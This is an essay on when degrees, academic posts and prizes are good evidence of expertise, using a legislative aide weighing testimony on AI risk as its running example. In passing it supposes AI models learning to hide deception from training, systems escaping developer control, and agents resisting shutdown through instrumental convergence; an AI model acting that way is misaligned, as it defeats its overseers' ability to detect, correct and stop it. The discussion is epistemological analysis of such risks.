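# Credentials and institutional standing as evidence of competence and as a source of prejudice

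## What credentials are and why hearers use them

A credential is a formal mark of training or achievement given by an institution, such as a degree, an academic post or a prize. People use credentials to decide whom to believe on matters they cannot check for themselves. Philosophers have long worried about this practice. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. The same worry comes up in the dispute over AI risk, the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) does harm on a very large scale. Several influential early researchers on that danger were self-taught, and both the sceptics and the alarmed now cite the academic honours of people on their side.

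Suppose a legislator's aide is writing a briefing on AI risk. A computer science professor tells her that training an AI model to stop deceiving its users may only teach it to hide the deception better. A man with no degree, who learned the subject from textbooks and online courses, tells her the same thing. The aide knows no machine learning and could not follow the relevant experiments, and the briefing is due on Friday. Most people in her position would believe the professor more readily. The claim is equally true whoever makes it, so if she is right to respond differently, the reason must lie in what she knows about the two speakers.

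Whether people believe what they hear depends in large part, as the philosopher Jennifer Lackey (2018) notes in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, on how credible they take the speaker to be. Credibility in this sense is how far a hearer takes a speaker to be competent and sincere on a matter, so it is a fact about the hearer's attitude. Competence is a fact about the speaker: the actual ability to get questions in a domain right. What the professor and the self-taught man both offer the aide is testimony, which Miranda Fricker, in *Group Testimony?*, takes to be simply the act of telling someone something. (Other philosophers draw the line elsewhere. C. A. J. Coady counts only tellings by competent speakers, while Lackey's definition is wide enough to take in words that somebody overhears.)

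The professor also has institutional standing, the reputation a person gets from belonging to a university, laboratory or other organisation. Standing and credentials usually go together, but a person can have either without the other. An engineer who left school at sixteen and now works at a famous laboratory has plenty of standing and no degree, while someone with a doctorate who writes alone at home has a credential but little standing.

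The aide may not need any of this if Tyler Burge and Richard Foley are right that a bare assertion gives a hearer some reason to accept it, so long as nothing counts against it. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) leaves that question open, because facts about the speaker can outweigh the default either way. If a stranger in the street states a sophisticated piece of mathematics, it surely matters whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. Or suppose you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed, and you believe somebody nearby who is describing the passing traffic. You stop believing the descriptions when you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

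### Experts and people with the reputation of experts

Goldman defines an expert without reference to institutions. In his objective sense, an expert in a domain has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Because the majority may be badly misinformed, the expert must also know a substantial body of truths by some absolute (and admittedly vague) standard, and have the skill to apply that knowledge to new questions. A reputational expert is a person whom many people take to be an expert of this kind, rightly or wrongly. In *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann gives obvious examples of people who are experts in only one of these senses: scientific geniuses whom nobody recognises, and charlatans whom many people believe to be experts.

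Being an expert seems to be different from being recognized as one, although some people think expertise consists only in how others treat you. Rogelio Miranda Vilchis (2025), in *Expertise Explained*, defends an objective view partly on the ground that a purely social one has trouble with frauds, and this objection looks decisive. If recognition made someone an expert, a fraud whom everyone believed would not be a fraud. It would also make no sense to ask whether a professorship is good evidence of competence, because the professorship would be part of competence. Recognition still has practical effects for an expert. *Expertise and Society* points out that a person whom other experts judge incompetent may get no doctorate and no publications, and a person whom novices distrust may be right but ignored.

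Grundmann objects to Goldman's definition for a different reason, which is that counting true beliefs includes the wrong people. He imagines Max, who can't do advanced mathematics but asks his close friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician, whenever he wants to know something. Max's mathematical beliefs are therefore plentiful and nearly always true, but he is clearly not a mathematician. Grundmann instead defines an expert as someone who has more evidence about the domain than most people, reasons better from it, and is sufficiently competent on that basis. This seems a better definition of "expert", but it makes less difference to the aide, who wants a true answer and so needs a competent speaker, however he came by his competence. Max would serve her well as long as Andrew kept answering his questions.

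Grundmann's other case is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who could grasp correct solutions to hard problems without having proofs of them. Grundmann uses him to show that an expert need not understand why the answers are right. Ramanujan is also a clear example of competence without credentials. When he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913, he was a clerk in Madras with no degree.

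### The novice and the two experts

Hardy could judge the letter because he knew mathematics. Philip Kitcher calls this direct calibration, in which a scientist uses his own opinions about the subject to work out how much authority another scientist deserves. Ramanujan's fellow clerks presumably could not do this, and Goldman is interested in people like them. His novice either has no opinions in the domain or has too little confidence in them to use them as a test. Goldman also stipulates that the novice will not be able to become an expert before having to decide, for reasons such as time, cost or ability.

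Goldman then considers a harder case, in which a novice hears two putative experts contradict each other. In the aide's case, the professor would now say that ordinary testing would catch a model that hides its deception, and the self-taught man would say that it would not. A default right to believe what people say doesn't help the aide here, because she cannot believe both. Grundmann remarks that asking each of them whether he is a real expert won't help either, since false experts and overconfident ones would also say yes. She might listen to their arguments, but many of the premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which people outside the field cannot know to be true or false, and she is just as badly placed to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

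Goldman compares someone who must judge between experts to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime and has no view about who did it, but he can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each witness's eyesight is. So it is possible to assess a source without assessing what the source says. Goldman looks for similar ways to assess experts and finds five sorts of evidence, including the appraisals of other experts. Credentials are one form of such appraisal.

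On his account, a credential reports a judgement that the novice could not have made. Examiners who know the field certify that a candidate has mastered the methods and knows the propositions they consider fundamental. The aide cannot examine the professor in machine learning, but a university already has, and she can read the result on a business card. This makes credentials useful, but their worth depends on what the examiners themselves know, because a degree ultimately records agreement with the people who award it. Phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, could have examined their students rigorously and awarded diplomas only to the best. The diplomas would still not have certified an ability to read character, because nobody can read it from a skull.

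Goldman argues that novices can have reason to trust certifiers because laypeople can sometimes see for themselves that certain experts succeed, as when a treatment works or a spacecraft lands on the moon. If those experts train others, the trainees plausibly have comparable skill, and a degree from the institution that trained them is evidence of it. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that people use criteria like Goldman's and that the criteria are reasonable, but he argues that novices can use them only to extend trust they already have to new people and new claims. He thinks novices would need the expertise they lack to use the criteria as an independent check on whether their trust is well placed.

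Levy's point seems largely correct for credentials. An aide who already trusts universities can extend that trust to a professor she has never heard of. An aide who believes that technology companies have bought the computer science departments will learn very little from the same title, and nothing printed on the diploma can correct her if she is wrong. In medicine or engineering, she can instead judge experts by their visible successes, as Goldman suggests. That helps less with predictions about AI systems more capable than any yet built, because she cannot wait for the outcome.

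### Good informants and the marks they carry

Goldman's novice is one example of a person who needs information that somebody else has. Edward Craig, in *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, tells a story about such people to explain why every human society would develop a concept of knowledge. Fricker retells the story, in which the members of a minimal society need true beliefs to survive. They cannot learn enough from their own eyes and ears, so they must draw on what others have found out. Since some people are wrong or dishonest, they must be able to tell good informants from bad ones.

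A good informant, on this account, has three features. She is likely enough to be right about the question at hand, she is trustworthy in that she will neither lie nor hold back the answer, and she has what Craig calls indicator properties, by which an inquirer can recognise that she is competent and trustworthy. Fricker's example is someone up a tree when others want to know whether a predator is coming. They can tell that she is in a position to know because they can see that she is up a tree, even though they cannot see what she sees.

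A doctorate does roughly for the aide what the tree does for the people on the ground, but it is much less obvious why. Anyone can see why height helps with spotting predators. To use a doctorate as evidence, the aide has to know what it is and believe that universities require real work for it and that the work has some bearing on her question. A doctorate is also much better evidence of competence than of honesty. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove distortion, since companies may have picked better drugs to study, but differences in training seem unlikely to explain it.

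In Craig's imagined society, somebody who knows the answer but has no visible mark of knowing it is not a good informant, because nobody can pick her out. In real societies, as Fricker explains, a person can count as knowing something whether or not anyone can recognise that she knows it, so the self-taught man can know exactly what the professor knows without having the mark.

Power partly determines who gets credentials. Fricker argues that hearers everywhere need a norm of credibility, a working rule about whom to believe, and that in real societies this norm is likely to imitate the structures of social power. In 1890 Philippa Fawcett scored higher than any man in Cambridge University's final mathematics examination, but she received no degree because Cambridge did not grant women full degrees until 1948. Until then, a hearer who treated a Cambridge degree as a sign of mathematical ability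 was relying on fairly good evidence but was also, without any ill will, overlooking every woman who had that ability. Fricker draws a moderate conclusion from such cases, rejecting both the traditional view that politics has no bearing on the theory of knowledge and the view that reason is nothing more than power.

### AI risk research and the two questions

AI risk research studies how advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and what might prevent it. Some of the work is technical, such as making a system pursue the aims its developers intend, and some is closer to philosophy, forecasting or policy. Much of the early work happened outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who attended neither high school nor college, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It was funded by donations and later became the Machine Intelligence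 Research Institute. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. Within universities, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. Universities and AI companies now do much of the research. But in the early years the subject had no established body of examiners, so nobody could have earned a degree in it, and hearers had to judge speakers by credentials from neighbouring fields or without credentials at all.

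That leaves the aide with two questions. The first is how much evidence the professorship gives her. Fricker thinks it is obvious enough that hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. Lackey treats this rule as something that needs working out. Even if Fricker is right, the rule doesn't specify how much a degree or a post should matter to someone who has already heard the claim and knows a few other things about the speaker.

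The aide is using the credential as a prejudice if, roughly, she would keep her judgement despite counter-evidence. Giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve is a mistake, and prejudice makes it the wrong that Fricker (2007) describes in *Testimonial Injustice*. Ranking the professor above the self-taught man on first meeting them does not settle whether she is prejudiced, since her evidence may support that ranking. It would be more revealing to see whether she revises it if she learns, before Friday, that the self-taught man ran the experiments the professor was describing.

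## How much a degree or post should change a hearer's mind

The professorship should raise the aide's opinion of the professor only if competent people are more likely than others to become professors. In most established fields they probably are. The most obvious reason is that somebody who spends five years studying machine learning usually ends up knowing more about it. Universities also choose whom to train, and a doctoral programme with a good admissions committee would produce able graduates even if it taught them nothing. Examiners then fail some of those who did not learn enough.

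The economist Michael Spence gave another reason in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A degree can be evidence of ability just because it costs able people less to get. In his example, some workers produce goods worth 1 and others produce goods worth 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. A unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, perhaps because they find the work easier. Suppose that employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A more productive worker who gets the schooling keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 she would earn without it. A less productive worker would keep only 0.5, so he does not get the schooling. Employers are then right to pay graduates more, even though the schooling taught them nothing useful. The same thing happens for any requirement between 1 and 2 units.

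A degree is weaker evidence of ability when how hard it is to get depends on something else. A diploma mill sells degrees to everybody at the same price. An able person who has to support a family at eighteen may find it harder to get a degree than a dull person with rich parents does. The more common such cases are, the less a hearer can learn from whether somebody has a degree.

It also matters to the aide which of these explanations applies. Training and examinations cover a particular subject at a particular time, so a 1985 doctorate in AI may have included very little of the machine learning she is writing about. Selection and signalling are better evidence of intelligence and persistence, which stay useful for longer, but many people with both qualities know nothing about deceptive AI models. A post can be more up-to-date evidence than a degree, because a department hiring a professor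 can consider the candidate's work since graduating.

### A worked example

How much a credential should change a hearer's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a competent speaker is to hold it than an incompetent one. Suppose that one in ten public speakers on a subject is competent, and that 60 per cent of the competent speakers and 10 per cent of the rest hold a relevant doctorate. The likelihood ratio of a doctorate is then 60/10, or 6. A doctorate therefore raises the odds that a speaker is competent from 1 to 9 to 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40 per cent.

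In a hypothetical group of 1,000 speakers, 100 are competent. Of these, 60 have doctorates, as do 90 of the other 900. So 60 of the 150 speakers with doctorates are competent, or 40 per cent, compared with 40 of the 850 without, or about 4.7 per cent.

Suppose the field is young and only 30 per cent of competent speakers have a relevant doctorate, perhaps because few universities teach the subject.

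| | Established field | Young field |
|---|---|---|
| Competent speakers with a doctorate | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Other speakers with a doctorate | 90 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Likelihood ratio of a doctorate | 6 | 3 |
| Chance that a speaker with a doctorate is competent | 40% | 25% |
| Chance that a speaker without one is competent | 4.7% | about 8% |

In the young field, a hearer who learns that a speaker has no doctorate should lower her estimate only slightly, from 10 per cent to about 8. If she listened only to people with doctorates, she would miss 70 of the 100 speakers worth hearing. Clark, in *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?*, worries that relying on formal qualifications may systematically undervalue expertise that people gain outside the usual PhD path. On these numbers, the loss matters even in the established field, where 40 competent speakers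 have no doctorate, but it is much larger in the young one.

The doctorate is far from conclusive in either field. Most of the people who hold one in this example are not competent, because incompetent speakers so outnumber competent ones. If half of all speakers were competent, the same doctorate with the same ratio of 6 would take a hearer from 50 per cent to about 86. The result also depends heavily on the share of incompetent speakers who hold the degree, which people rarely consider. If that share were 20 per cent instead of 10, a doctorate in the established field would be no stronger evidence than one in the young field.

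These percentages are only illustrative, and the aide would have to guess the real ones. She should also consider how each speaker was chosen. The organisers of a hearing might invite everyone with a doctorate, but invite other people only if their work has impressed somebody on the staff. If that brings in half of the 40 competent speakers without doctorates and one in forty of the 810 who are not competent, about 20 of each will turn up. A speaker without a doctorate then has a roughly even chance of being competent, which is better than the 40 per cent for speakers who have one. So the aide might be wrong to mark down the self-taught man if he had to pass a harder test to be invited.

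### Several credentials from the same source

The professor has a doctorate and a chair, and may have a prize as well. It would be a mistake to multiply the odds by 6 for each of them, which would raise the aide's estimate from 10 per cent to 96. Goldman explains why in his discussion of experts who agree with one another.

Let H be some hypothesis, X the fact that one expert believes it, and Y the fact that a second expert believes it too. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is

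[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The left-hand fraction measures the evidence a hearer gets from the first expert alone. The right-hand fraction measures what the second expert adds, and it can easily equal 1, which means he adds nothing. This happens if he is a disciple who believes whatever the first expert believes, because he would agree whether or not H was true. It also happens if he follows the first expert only 40 per cent of the time, so long as he is just as likely to do so when H is false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. He concludes that a hearer should not simply side with the larger group of experts, and he would not think creationists more credible than evolutionary biologists just because there were more of them.

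The same arithmetic applies to a person's credentials, since the people who award one have usually seen the others. Suppose that 40 per cent of doctorate holders are competent, and that half of the competent ones get university posts, compared with a quarter of the incompetent ones. A post then doubles the odds that a doctorate holder is competent, raising the probability from 40 per cent to 57 per cent. But if the hiring committee considered only applicants with doctorates and chose among them by lot, the post would add no further evidence of competence. Similarly, a prize adds little to the evidence from a post if the prize committee was impressed mainly by the post.

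A credential shows that its holder agrees with the people who award it, and a whole profession can be mistaken about what its members know. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in *House of Cards* (1994) that the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically very doubtful, even though the profession valued credentials highly. If Dawes was right and licensed therapists are no better than other people at some skill, such as predicting which patients will become violent, a licence has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that skill. However hard the licence was to get, a hearer should then ignore it when judging that skill.

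### Other evidence about experts

Goldman thinks credentials are only part of the evidence a novice can use. His five sources are the arguments experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people in a position to judge experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias such as an employer's stake in the answer, and track records.

Arguments are on the list because, as Goldman points out, a novice who cannot follow them can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert has a reply to everything the other says, and the other never manages to answer back, the best explanation may be that the first one knows more. The novice can reach that conclusion without knowing whether any of the replies were correct. Goldman admits that this inference is delicate, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed than he is.

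He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Anybody may later be able to answer a question that only experts can answer now. Ordinary people in 2001 could not say whether a solar eclipse would occur in Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such questions right in advance, people who know no astronomy can tell that she knows something they don't. Luck is an especially poor explanation when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor chooses from tens of thousands of drugs and picks one that works.

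A good track record is usually better evidence of competence than a doctorate because it is harder to get without being competent. Incompetent people sometimes finish doctorates, but they rarely make a long series of correct and surprising predictions. Most experts have no such record that a novice could look up, which is largely why people rely on credentials instead.

### Who certifies the certifiers

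Scott Brewer, a legal scholar, is less hopeful than Goldman. In *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998), he asks whether judges and jurors without scientific training can have good reason to believe one scientific witness over another. Jurors can look at the witnesses' credentials, but they then need to know which credentials show real expertise. The obvious way to find out is to ask the experts in the field, which requires already knowing who the experts are. If jurors pick them out by their credentials, the same question comes up again, and so on indefinitely.

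Brewer thinks a more serious problem is that opposing experts in a trial often have equally good credentials. When they do, he thinks a juror will do no better on average than someone tossing a coin. He proposes giving such decisions to people with both legal authority and scientific training.

The regress seems less damaging than it did at first, because the visible successes that Goldman relies on can stop it. Where nobody has had any yet, a hearer can stop only at an institution she already trusts, and she should be less confident. The problem of equal credentials is harder to solve, but it follows from the arithmetic. If both witnesses have doctorates, the likelihood ratios cancel and the juror's odds are unchanged. She can still try Goldman's other sources. *No Need to Toss a Coin*, an article on Brewer, Goldman and the philosopher Ward Jones, concludes that no single criterion or set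 of criteria will let a non-expert make a justified choice in every case, which is a much weaker claim than that she must always guess.

### Anderson's ranking of experts

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that ordinary citizens can do rather well. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, ranks the people who might testify on a scientific question, from least to most expert:

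1. laypeople
2. people with a science degree, or a professional degree in a distant applied science
3. scientists with a PhD in another field
4. scientists from another field whose skills bear on the question, such as a statistician checking the statistics
5. scientists with a PhD in the field
6. scientists who regularly publish in the field's peer-reviewed journals
7. scientists whose findings other experts in the field build on
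8. leaders of the field, who opened up major lines of research or won its highest honours

She thinks that testimony deserves more weight at each higher level, and that the weight rises especially steeply over the last three. This means that formal training matters most in the lower half of the ranking. Higher up, a person's place depends on whether other researchers publish, cite and use their work. Under the definitions, a self-taught person who publishes in the subject's journals could outrank a PhD who has done no research since graduating.

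Anderson also wants citizens to check whether an expert is honest and answers criticism, which they can often do without understanding the science. In her example, somebody who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils that leads from four-legged land animals to modern whales, and the first speaker merely repeats his claim. A listener who has never heard of these animals can still notice that he did not answer the palaeontologist.

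She claims that anyone with a high school education and web access can easily apply these tests, and she tries them on climate change. The first permanent result of a Google search for "global warming" was the Wikipedia article, which linked to one on scientific opinion. That article described a 2004 survey of the research literature by the historian Naomi Oreskes, in which 75 per cent of the papers accepted or assumed that humans were changing the climate and none rejected that view.

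This does seem easy for climate science, which is a large field with a strong consensus and an encyclopaedia article about it. When experts have not converged, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement. An aide writing a briefing can do so and report that the experts disagree, but she still has to choose whose arguments to include.

Laypeople say they value credentials. Johnson (2022), in *An Audience-Centered Analysis of Cues to Which Group of Disputing Scientists*, asked Americans to rate 22 cues for deciding which of two groups of scientists was right about dark matter, dietary salt or nanotechnology. Overall, they gave the highest ratings to the scientists' experience, the quality of the research and the scientists' credentials. These ratings are weak evidence of what people do. In the focus groups Johnson ran beforehand, the 35 participants mostly talked about other things, such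 as who had money at stake and who had been right before.

### Whether novices can use the criteria

Levy doubts that novices have the expertise to use either Goldman's criteria or Anderson's. To learn anything from agreement among many experts, for example, a novice must know whether they reached their views independently enough. But scientists constantly and properly rely on one another. A biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust, and few members of a large laboratory could repeat all of their colleagues' work. How much they should rely on one another differs by field, and only someone who knows the field can tell when reliance has become groupthink. Citation counts have the same weakness, since a dissenter's supporters will say that the mainstream unfairly ignores him.

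Credentials are easier to look up, but Levy notes that in lasting disputes, both sides have excellent ones. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the campaigners who cast doubt on climate science. Opponents of the COVID vaccines cite Robert Malone, who describes himself as the inventor of mRNA technology. Such campaigners also set up their own institutions and prizes, which look much like the originals to an outsider.

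Levy is probably right about disputes of this kind, including the one over AI risk, but this does not show that credentials are weak evidence in general. People keep arguing about the questions that credentials and track records failed to settle, and stop discussing the ones they did settle. Levy himself says that if track records could settle a dispute, people would usually have used them already. It is easy, for example, to choose between a cardiologist and a neighbour who thinks that heart attacks come from bad posture. So a doctorate can have a high likelihood ratio across all the speakers a person meets in a year and still be useless for choosing between the two who appear before a committee.

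### Education and work samples in hiring

Employers face the aide's problem whenever they hire someone, and they later find out how well that person did the job. Psychologists can therefore measure how well different facts about applicants predict performance. They usually report a correlation, which is 0 if the predictor is useless and 1 if it is perfect. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) gives a correlation of 0.10 for years of education and 0.54 for work samples, in which applicants do part of the job while somebody scores them.

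If education and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.10 means that the better educated of two randomly chosen workers will be the better performer about 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. With a correlation of 0.54, the worker who did better on the work sample will be the better performer about 68 per cent of the time.

The figure for work samples now looks too high. Employers have performance records only for the people they hired, and if they hired only high scorers, those people's scores will vary little and the correlation will be too low. Earlier reviewers adjusted their figures upwards to allow for this. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argue that many of the adjustments were too large, and conclude that the true relationships are considerably weaker than psychologists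 had thought. Their estimate for work samples is 0.33, which corresponds to picking the better of two workers about 61 per cent of the time. The estimate for cognitive ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions, had the highest estimate, at 0.42. Some personnel researchers defend the older adjustments, but even the lower figure for work samples is about three times the 0.10 that Schmidt and Hunter gave for education.

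The 0.10 figure is not a reason for the aide to ignore the professor's doctorate. It comes from comparing people who do the same sort of job, most of whom needed similar schooling to get it. An extra year of education might not predict which of two surgeons is better, but a medical degree is excellent evidence of which of two strangers can remove an appendix. Years of education are also a much cruder measure than a doctorate in the relevant subject.

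The figure for work samples does not apply neatly to research either. In most of these studies, good performance meant good ratings from a supervisor, often in jobs where mistakes show up within days or weeks. A researcher can please everyone in the department for a decade and still be wrong about the main question. Even so, a person's past research is probably a better guide to their future research than their years of university, because it is closer to what the hearer wants to predict.

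However, a work sample is useful only to someone who can assess it, and the aide cannot tell a good machine learning experiment from a bad one. If she knows a researcher whose judgement she trusts, she could ask them to spend an hour reviewing both speakers' work before Friday. She would probably learn more from the researcher's opinion than from comparing the speakers' CVs.

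## When a credential certifies competence in a different question

The professor's post is in machine learning, which is only part of the aide's subject, AI risk. The post is good evidence that the professor can tell her whether a certain kind of training will stop a model from deceiving people. But the professor may know no more than she does about what governments would do if an AI system escaped its developer's control. As evidence of competence, the same credential can have a likelihood ratio of 6 for one question and about 1 for another, and the person who holds it may not notice the difference.

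### Epistemic trespassing

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When researchers tested the treatment and did not find these effects, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud. Companies that made vitamin C paid for his campaign.

Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) uses Linus Pauling as an example of an epistemic trespasser, someone competent in one field who passes judgement on a question in a field where they are not. Pauling's Nobel Prize in Chemistry was excellent evidence that he understood molecules but poor evidence that he understood cancer, though it probably made people more willing to believe him about cancer too.

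For Ballantyne, a field is a set of questions, which can be very narrow. An expert in it, much as in Grundmann's definition, has enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. So the self-taught man isn't trespassing on machine learning if he has learned enough of it, but a professor who works on recognising faces in photographs could be trespassing when she talks about deceptive language models. Ballantyne objects when people hold confident opinions about questions outside their field, but he doesn't mind them looking into those questions.

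Trespassing is hardest to avoid on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A geologist who feels sure of the answer knows that there is relevant evidence she has not seen or could not interpret, and Ballantyne argues that this should make her less sure. A mechanic who runs a single reliable test on an engine has reason to think it is enough, but the geologist has reason to doubt that geology alone can answer her question.

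Ballantyne allows that trespassers sometimes have an excuse, but he thinks good excuses are rare. A trespasser can ignore another field if she has reason to think it has nothing useful to offer. He thinks this is true of astrology, even though astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks. But he warns that it is much easier to think a field is worthless than to know that it is. She would also have an excuse if the evidence from her own field settled the question, but then it would be hard to explain why well-informed people were still arguing about it.

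He expects many trespassers to say that their skills carry over to the other field. Psychologists have studied when this happens. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys shot at a target under water, and when the experimenters changed its depth, boys who had learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had not. But in another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same structure. In a study of how people interpret documents from the American Revolution, skills carried over partly. Specialists in American history did better than other historians, but historians as a group did better than high school students.

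Skills carry over less well the further the new task is from the old one. A trespasser with the right skills may also lack the new field's evidence. Ballantyne thinks the best sign that someone's skills have carried over is a track record in the new field. We would test a classical pianist's claim that he can also play jazz in a similar way, by asking him to play some.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers can claim the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. By deferring, they mean taking other people's opinions and the shape of the existing debate very seriously. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* (Noahpinion), Noah Smith makes a more basic objection. He asks who decides which group owns a question, and complains that Ballantyne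 never considers whether trespassing might have systematic benefits.

Ballantyne seems right about Pauling. It was clear which field he had entered, because doctors had a tested method for finding out whether a treatment works, and he rejected the results they got with it. Smith's question is much harder when no profession has a tested method for resolving the issue in dispute.

### Which discipline covers AI risk

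Predicting whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 requires expertise in several fields. Estimating how quickly AI systems will improve takes machine learning and forecasting. Judging whether those systems will pursue aims that nobody intended takes machine learning and some decision theory, the study of how agents choose. Assessing whether such a system could break out of the computers it runs on takes security engineering, and predicting how companies and governments would respond takes social science. A prize for inventing a way to train neural networks is excellent evidence of competence on the machine learning parts of the question, but very weak evidence of competence on the rest.

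People from different disciplines may be predicting different things. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists usually forecast when it will change the economy. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. But Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. So even if the aide knew which discipline to ask, she could still get conflicting answers.

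Survey findings about what "AI experts" believe depend partly on how researchers define an expert, and their definitions differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes computer scientists, economists and technologists. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for people with at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role or at least one peer-reviewed paper. That definition includes an engineer finishing the first year of a first machine learning job, but probably excludes an economist who has spent decades studying how new technologies spread.

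The aide can avoid some of the difficulty by splitting up the question. She could ask the professor about training, a security engineer about break-outs and a political scientist about governments. Ballantyne also counts conditional claims as part of an expert's own field, so the professor could say that some deceptive models will get through if companies rely on this kind of training alone, without having to say whether companies will do so.

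Somebody then has to combine the answers, which is harder than multiplying a few probabilities because the answers depend on one another. For example, governments might respond faster to a system that failed in an obvious way than to one that hid its failures. Ballantyne suggests that people who cross into other fields work with colleagues from those fields, who can check their answers. This is sensible, but he admits that a trespasser may still be unable to tell whether a colleague represents the other field well.

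Nearly everyone, including the professor and the self-taught man, lacks expertise in some part of the whole question. That is a reason for both of them to be less confident, but it gives the aide little reason to prefer one to the other. The professor still has an advantage on the parts that depend on how people train AI models, unless the self-taught man has learned them equally well.

### What machine learning researchers know about AI safety

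Field surveyed AI experts to find out how much they know about AI safety research. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About 66 per cent were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. These percentages would fit 86 people having answered the question about their work, in which case only about eight were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey.

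Respondents rated how well they knew several concepts from each subject. The table gives the percentages who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people | 58% | 63% |
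| Instrumental convergence | the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 80% |
| Logistic regression | a basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimization | choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% | 26% |
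| Markov random fields | a way to represent how variables depend on their neighbours | 41% | 44% |

Instrumental convergence is central to many arguments about AI risk. A system can usually pursue its goal better if nobody switches it off, so systems with quite different goals might all resist being switched off. Field writes in his abstract that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of the concept. His detailed results show that 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and about another 16 per cent knew a little about it. The abstract therefore understates what the experts knew, although a large share, 63 per cent, still knew this basic idea by name at most.

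The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. The better people knew instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity statistically accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. The gap was bigger on whether we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

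Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, reading the arguments should make people more concerned, and his survey included a small test of this. Respondents answered the same questions before and after reading one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that avoided AGI and extinction. Concern rose slightly, but Field could not show that the reading had caused the rise. This is weak evidence against his suggestion, because only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, and five minutes is too short to learn a research literature.

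The correlation could also run the other way, with people who already worry about AI going on to learn the vocabulary. This is very likely true of the safety researchers, who need the terms for their work and who affect the results despite being few. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and 15 per cent of 25 is about four people. If all eight safety researchers were in that group and none of them thought we could always turn off the AIs, which fits their average answer, leaving them out would raise the 15 per cent to about 24. That is still below 41 per cent, but it is based on only about 17 people.

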